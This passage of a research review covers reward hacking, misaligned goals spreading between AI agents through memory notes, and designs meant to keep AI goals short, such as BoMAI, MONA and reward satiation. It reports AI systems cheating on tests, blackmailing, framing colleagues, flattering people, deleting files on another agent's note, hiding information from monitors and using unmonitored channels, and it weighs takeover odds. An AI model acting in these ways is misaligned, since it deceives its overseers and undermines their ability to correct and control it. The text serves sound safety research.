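These simple learners had nothing like an ambition, but a company that kept whichever agents and memory files had performed best would be selecting in a similar way. Deployment may offer more opportunity for such selection than training does. One comment on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* points out that an AI's work in deployment isn't deleted straight away, so later copies can affect the same project.

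### When cheating leads to wider misbehaviour

Mallen's argument needs at least one copy with an ambitious goal, and training an AI to cheat may make such goals more common. A November 2025 Anthropic study found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) obtained a similar result by training an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, on 103 coding problems with faulty tests and giving it hints about how to cheat.

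By the end of training, models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. The models then faced tests set in invented situations. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AIs. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. Models that had learned to cheat misbehaved more overall, while the others showed no increase in misbehavior.

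The effect largely disappeared when the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, although the models still cheated. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour comes from what a model associates with cheating. Jose and Stastny then tried to change this association in advance by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model readily endorsed the idea, but after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

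A model that frames a colleague to expand its own role is seeking more than a score on a coding test, but its behaviour in an invented situation doesn't show that it has a lasting goal. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found a milder effect. Training a model to cheat on code raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it to be sycophantic raised cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%. A model whose only goal is its evaluator's approval could both cheat and flatter.

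### What agents do with what they inherit

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one agent could use memory to pass a harmful goal to another. In one of its 20 scenarios, the first agent's instructions lead it to regard a folder as a security risk. It doesn't have permission to delete files, so it leaves a note. A second agent, which has ordinary instructions, an unrelated task and permission to delete files, reads the note and deletes the folder, which holds the team's only copy of its operating guides.

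Across ten models, the second agent carried out the harmful goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions had stated that goal explicitly. When the instructions described only the first agent's character and values, the figure was 18%. The second agent never did so when the first had ordinary instructions. The researchers compared possible defences on 156 combinations of model and scenario:

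| Condition | Runs in which the second agent carried out the goal |
|---|---|
| Shared memory with no defence | 71% |
| Another AI screens each note | 34% |
| No memory tools, but shared files | 11% |

Without memory tools, the first agent wrote the goal in an ordinary file in 74% of sessions, but later agents often failed to find it.

In five of eight tests, the note still worked almost as well after 100 sessions in which agents added unrelated material to the memory. The three notes that lost their effect had the most harmful goals. In one case, an agent in the eleventh session recorded a warning that the instruction was malicious, and later agents stopped following it.

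These results are stronger evidence that memory can carry a plan than that it can change a goal, because the second agent may have been following what looked like an instruction. The rates are also weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers created the harmful goals through prompts and used an automated search to find prompts that worked.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring a change of goal. They told agents to maximize a simulated fund's profits while messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. Most models kept to the original goal for 30 steps, but several of these drifted when they took over from an older model that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. In a related test, some models invested new money for profit but failed to sell the environmental stocks they had inherited, which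 looks more like inertia than a new goal.

The instability argument also requires a goal to survive many handovers. In one experiment in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents met briefly and then forgot the conversation, keeping only their files. The researchers used another AI to write messages that would spread, and repeatedly revised the most successful ones. Some messages spread well but lost their original point. A call for AI rights became little more than advice to treat the next AI as real, and a message about AI supremacy became an offer to write some monitoring scripts. So the messages that agents copy may not be the ambitious ones. The researchers could keep a message's content intact by telling agents to copy it word for word, but a goal that arose by chance might not come with such an instruction.

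Harmful ideas spread less easily than harmless ones, and some models rejected the harmful ones altogether. Agents with ordinary work to do often forgot to pass a message on. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune, and some of the warned agents persuaded others to remove the message from their files. Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such messages but no sign that any had been very successful.

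### Whether people would notice the spread

A goal that spreads through memory has to pass through files, messages or code, all of which people can inspect. *towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* recognizes this advantage, but says that companies don't monitor every channel and probably won't, because of cost, privacy and security concerns. In July, OpenAI's staff failed to recognize a channel that agents had been using for weeks.

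Inspectors also have to recognize harmful notes. In Das and colleagues' experiments, screening reduced the success of plainly harmful goals from 48% of runs to 14%. It was less effective against goals that were harmful only in context, reducing their success from 68% to 40%, because those notes could look like ordinary policies or lessons from experience. *Thought Virus* describes an even less visible route, in which seemingly unrelated text gave one agent a bias that weakened as it spread through a network of six agents but did not disappear.

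Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview argued that the model wasn't careful or strategic enough to spread a harmful goal without someone noticing quickly. Redwood Research largely agrees, but expects this argument to stop being valid soon as models improve. Redwood adds that catching early attempts wouldn't show that later ones will fail, since AIs might mostly try when they see a good opportunity.

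Copies with short-lived goals might also be harder to convert than Mallen's argument suggests, because they would report a note, just as they would report a plot, if reporting it brought them more reward than following it. An ambitious copy would have to offer them a reward, make the request look like part of their job, or find copies with other motives it could appeal to. Experiments by Das and colleagues suggest that making the request look like part of the job can work well.

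### Whether short-lived goals are still to blame

If an ambitious goal does spread and leads to a takeover, the AIs that take over have beyond-episode goals. One can therefore object that the catastrophe still depends on such goals, even though the scenario was supposed to exclude them. Redwood Research accepts that the AIs may end up acting on other motives, but still counts this as a risk from fitness-seeking, because developers could have averted the catastrophe by preventing fitness-seeking.

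That reply assumes that an AI with better goals would have resisted. Unlike an episode reward-seeker, a well-meaning AI has a reason to report a harmful note even if nobody rewards it. But the second agents in Das and colleagues' experiments often obeyed the notes, even though they had no harmful instructions of their own. If well-meaning AIs are nearly as easy to redirect as episode reward-seekers, short-lived goals add little to this danger.

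The instability argument is still a serious challenge to anyone who relies on tests before release. A test could correctly show that an AI wants only reward on the current episode, and that result could be out of date a month later. The objection also doesn't apply to cheating that agents build up over many episodes, because each agent can continue to want only its own score.

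## Training and deployment designs meant to keep goals short

Developers can rely on an AI's goals ending with its episode only if they can produce such goals or make longer plans useless. Researchers have proposed sealing the AI in a room for the length of an episode, training it one step at a time, giving it smaller tasks, and guaranteeing its reward. The last two leave the AI's goals unchanged and try to make subversion a poor way to achieve them.

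### An AI in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed a system they call BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. Its computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to leave at any time, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and the AI gets 0 for every step that remained. The argument for its safety has four steps:

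1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize its reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room.
3. By then the episode is over and the operator has given all its rewards.
4. Influence over the outside world therefore can't increase the reward it wants.

The safety of this design depends on the sealed room as much as on the short horizon. With an internet connection, an AI that cared only about the next hour could spend that hour taking over whatever determined its reward. An AI in the sealed room that cared about next year could persuade the operator to do something after leaving that would increase its later reward.

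The AI also has to believe that its reward is final when the door opens. The operator's reward is stored as a number in the computer's memory, and the AI might suspect that its real reward is whatever that number says, even if it changes later. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would eventually alter the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the stored number has always matched the reward the operator gave, so nothing in the AI's experience would show that its suspicion is wrong.

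Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the AI favour hypotheses that need little memory. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts observations and rewards. Its initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory the program can use during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. A program that tracks the outside world during the episode should need more memory than one that models it as frozen until the door opens. If β is 0.5, a program that needs 20 more units of memory than an otherwise equal one starts with about a millionth of its weight.

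They prove two main results. BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions, and it needs the mentor less and less. Designers can also bring the probability that BoMAI eventually loses all interest in outside influence as close to 1 as they like by making β small enough. The proofs rest on three assumptions:

- The AI's hypotheses include the true account of the world and of the mentor's behaviour.
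- Any sufficiently accurate hypothesis on which outside influence pays needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to run, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside a vast number of alternatives. For the second, the researchers looked at ten simulated environments from a public leaderboard and found that successful programs tended to use larger networks in larger environments. They call this evidence preliminary, and it is only loosely related to the assumption.

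The guarantee also applies only in the long run. Cohen and colleagues had only informal arguments about the earlier period, even in a later version published in 2021. They expect the AI to learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

To isolate the room, their design puts the operator in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box that blocks radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole apparatus with the operator inside. The researchers think that a large company could afford this and that the operator's job would be much safer than a coal miner's.

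BoMAI can still mislead the operator, and it has an incentive to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people could keep adjusting their methods, for example by asking for a proposal in one episode and the best argument against it in the next. This is less reassuring for safety research, where a bad answer might do damage before anyone found the mistake.

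The AI might also blackmail the operator by threatening harm outside. The researchers answer that he could defeat any such threat by doing nothing after he left. That works only if he recognizes the danger, and he might not if a harmful plan seemed like a good one to carry out.

The main practical drawback is that a sealed AI can't do most of the work companies want, such as running experiments on their servers. Looser isolation is easier to defeat, as OpenAI's agents showed in July when they used a software service to communicate. The theorem also wouldn't apply to a current language model placed in the room. BoMAI pursues only the current episode's reward because its designers wrote that goal into the algorithm, but nobody can write a goal directly into a language model.

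### Training on one step at a time

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a method that developers could use on current models. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent at step *t* to maximize the expected value of

*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ shrinks later rewards. MONA trains it to maximize

*r*ₜ + *a*ₜ,

where *a*ₜ is the overseer's approval. This is a forecast of how useful the action will be later, which the overseer makes without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn to carry out a long plan, but only one whose steps each look worthwhile to the overseer.

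Suppose the earlier coding agent, which can weaken its final tests on the first day, gets a mark of 0.2 that day and a final reward of 1 if it does so, while honest work gets a mark of 0.6 and a final reward of 0.5. With γ equal to 1, ordinary training optimizes the total, which is 1.2 for weakening the tests and 1.1 for honest work, so it teaches the agent to weaken them. If the day's mark includes the reviewer's approval, MONA optimizes only that mark, which is 0.2 for weakening the tests and 0.6 for honest work, so it teaches the agent not to weaken them.

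In *MONA*, a team at Google DeepMind compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, copies of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the agent wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and submitted code that returned the list unchanged.

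The agents trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers ran each method ten times. They had told the model to behave like a bad programmer so that training could improve it, and they believe this subtly affected its learning.

In the second setting, the agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

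Ordinary training pushed the agent above that limit. It had learned to describe an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and then to reject the English one. Its performance dropped greatly when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications. The agent trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance.

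A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but the penalty may not be why the agent used a code. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the agent still hid the information in the tone of its summaries. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

The third setting was a simple simulation in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box, then push in two for twice the reward. Agents trained with MONA pushed in one. MONA also corrected an agent that was already cheating every time when training began, which shows that the method changes the agent's incentives and doesn't just make the cheat harder to discover.

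### How approval can bring the problem back

MONA loses its advantage if approval depends on what the action achieves. When a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision and the result was used as approval, the agent again learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary. Using a prediction market to forecast the result could cause the same problem, because traders might notice the hidden signal and bet on a high reward without reporting it.

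*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the box-pushing experiment. In the original team's released results, ordinary training ended with the agent cheating in 91.5% of cases, while MONA ended with no cheating and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath took these figures from that release, so they aren't an independent replication. He then replaced the perfect forecasts with approval from a classifier, a program trained to tell intended behaviour from cheating. In his best run, the agent never cheated but did what he intended only 11.9% of the time.

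That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The agent had barely learned to push boxes and had little opportunity to learn to cheat, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether a learned overseer is safe.

The most serious objection to MONA is that it teaches manipulation when the overseer approves of it. MONA removes the agent's incentive to influence its later rewards, but not its incentive to make its current action look better than it is. If the reviewer in the coding example mistook the weakened tests for sensible tidying and gave a mark of 0.7, MONA would teach the agent to weaken tests. Flattery takes only one step, as does leaving an unfavourable test out of a safety report. The researchers acknowledge this limit and recommend combining MONA with better methods of judging individual steps.

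"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" acknowledges that its method doesn't guarantee good behaviour even over several steps, because a model might have picked up a tendency to cheat from somewhere else. Developers have to choose steps small enough that no single one could do unacceptable harm. Nobody knows how small that would be for an AI far more capable than people.

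The drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognize as good. When the program AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, one of its best moves at first looked like a blunder to experts, who would probably not have approved it. How much performance is lost depends on the quality of the forecasts. MONA would find the best possible strategy with perfect forecasts, and would do at least as well as copying an expert if the forecasts were based on how well that expert would do from each position. The team doesn't recommend MONA for current systems and would first try closer monitoring.

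### An AI that cares about one action

MONA restricts what training rewards, and an agent trained this way could learn a set of good habits instead of a short-term goal. If the agent does come to want something like reward, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research expects MONA to make it more likely to want a high return on its current action than reward over the whole episode.

Mallen suggests that developers could use such an AI for ordinary work by training it with MONA, then setting the approval term to about zero and telling the AI they had done so. The AI would then work towards the final result as an episode reward-seeker would. But at each step it would want a high return only on its current action, and it could hardly take over anything with one action.

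But approval had discouraged long schemes. Without it, an early action that prepares to seize control of the reward can increase its own return if the AI later completes the scheme and rewards that action. An AI that cares only about its latest action has no reason to reward an earlier one, which is the hitchhiker problem again. Mallen thinks a single action also leaves little room to plan such cooperation. But he doesn't find this very reassuring, because even a slight regard for earlier actions would be enough to make the AI reward them.

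The idea is also less plausible if each action is a single word fragment, because the AI could do very little reasoning about each one. The MONA experiments measured only what the agents did, so they don't show that any agent had this goal.

### Giving an AI smaller tasks

Developers could also change the work they assign without changing how they train the AI. Redwood Research contrasts telling an AI to advance the frontier of AI capabilities with dividing that project among many AIs. One AI might only have to improve the data efficiency of training, using a small part of the budget.

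A smaller task can give an AI less time and money to try to exploit its overseers. It may also be easier to complete honestly, so fewer AIs would have nothing to lose by trying.

Redwood Research compares this inefficiency to that of a bureaucracy. Cotra suggested that dividing up a six-month project might take two months, which would make the project a third longer, not counting the time needed to fix pieces that don't fit together. Companies competing to release the best model may not accept such delays until they have seen some alarming subversion.

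A small task also offers little protection if the AI has a lot of access. In July, each of OpenAI's agents had to break only one program, but many had days to do it and all could reach a shared service. Developers would need to limit time, permissions and communication as well as the size of the task. They would also have to score each task separately and make sure the AI believed its episode ended with that task. But dividing up the work could help an AI with longer-term goals, because other AIs might complete parts of its plan without understanding them.

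### Guaranteeing the reward

Redwood Research's proposal to satiate AIs, by giving them whatever cheap reward they want unless they behave dangerously, is meant to make honest work too attractive to abandon. Redwood Research suggests finding the right payment by experiment:

1. Take a task like those the AI will do in real use.
2. Offer it a choice between a guaranteed payment, plus a bonus for good work, and a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most.
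3. Adjust the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two, and honour every choice it makes.
4. Repeat this for other kinds of task, then pay the AI accordingly in real use for as long as it appears to cooperate.

If the AI has no other unintended wants, it should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 0.99 times its confidence that developers will pay. That threshold is about 94% if the AI is 95% confident and just under 50% if it is 50% confident, so its trust in its developers matters as much as the size of the payment.

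The guarantee makes the largest difference on impossible tasks. In the earlier example, an AI given such a task had reason to attempt a takeover with only a 5% chance of success. If it fully believed the guarantee, it would need a 99% chance, because it would be rewarded whether or not it could do the task.

Even a fully trusted guarantee wouldn't stop the vastly superhuman AI from the same example. Redwood Research therefore doesn't expect satiation to restrain AIs vastly more powerful than people unless their goals are mostly good. Developers also can't easily satisfy an AI that always wants a higher number, or one that wants to disable its monitors.

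Some wants are also hard to test honestly. For example, an AI might want developers to store its weights permanently. The developers can't run repeated experiments with different offers, because in the end they will either store the weights or not.

A guaranteed reward could also make an AI lazy. Suppose developers guarantee a reward of 0.99 out of 1 and offer the remaining 0.01 as a bonus. If hard work raises the AI's chance of the bonus from 30% to 80%, it adds 0.005 to the expected reward, and an AI that would give up 0.02 of reward to avoid the effort won't work hard. If developers instead guarantee 0.9 and offer a bonus of 0.1, hard work adds 0.05 and the AI will make the effort. But on an impossible task it can then count on only 0.9, so a takeover with a 91% chance of success becomes worthwhile.

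Redwood Research thinks developers can test for this loss of effort and perhaps correct it with a little training. Developers would have more trouble if they kept training the AI on its everyday work, because the AI learns very little from a reward that is nearly the same for good and bad work. Redwood Research thinks satiation is most useful for an AI that mostly wants to help and can't yet take over, but whose desire for a high score makes its safety research sloppy.

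Developers might also try to choose in advance what an AI will want. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving a model a mild desire for high scores before reinforcement learning begins. If faulty rewards then teach it to cheat, training may strengthen this desire instead of a more dangerous one, much as a dam's spillway carries off excess water. Developers would satisfy the desire when they deploy the model.

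Ideally, such a model would believe what developers told it about its rewards, ignore offers from anyone else and keep the same desire when it reflected on its goals. Redwood Research warns that drawing attention to scores could also make the model cheat more often during training and pursue high scores more skilfully. If the model learned its most useful skills while chasing scores, it might be less willing or able to use those skills once it had the score it wanted.
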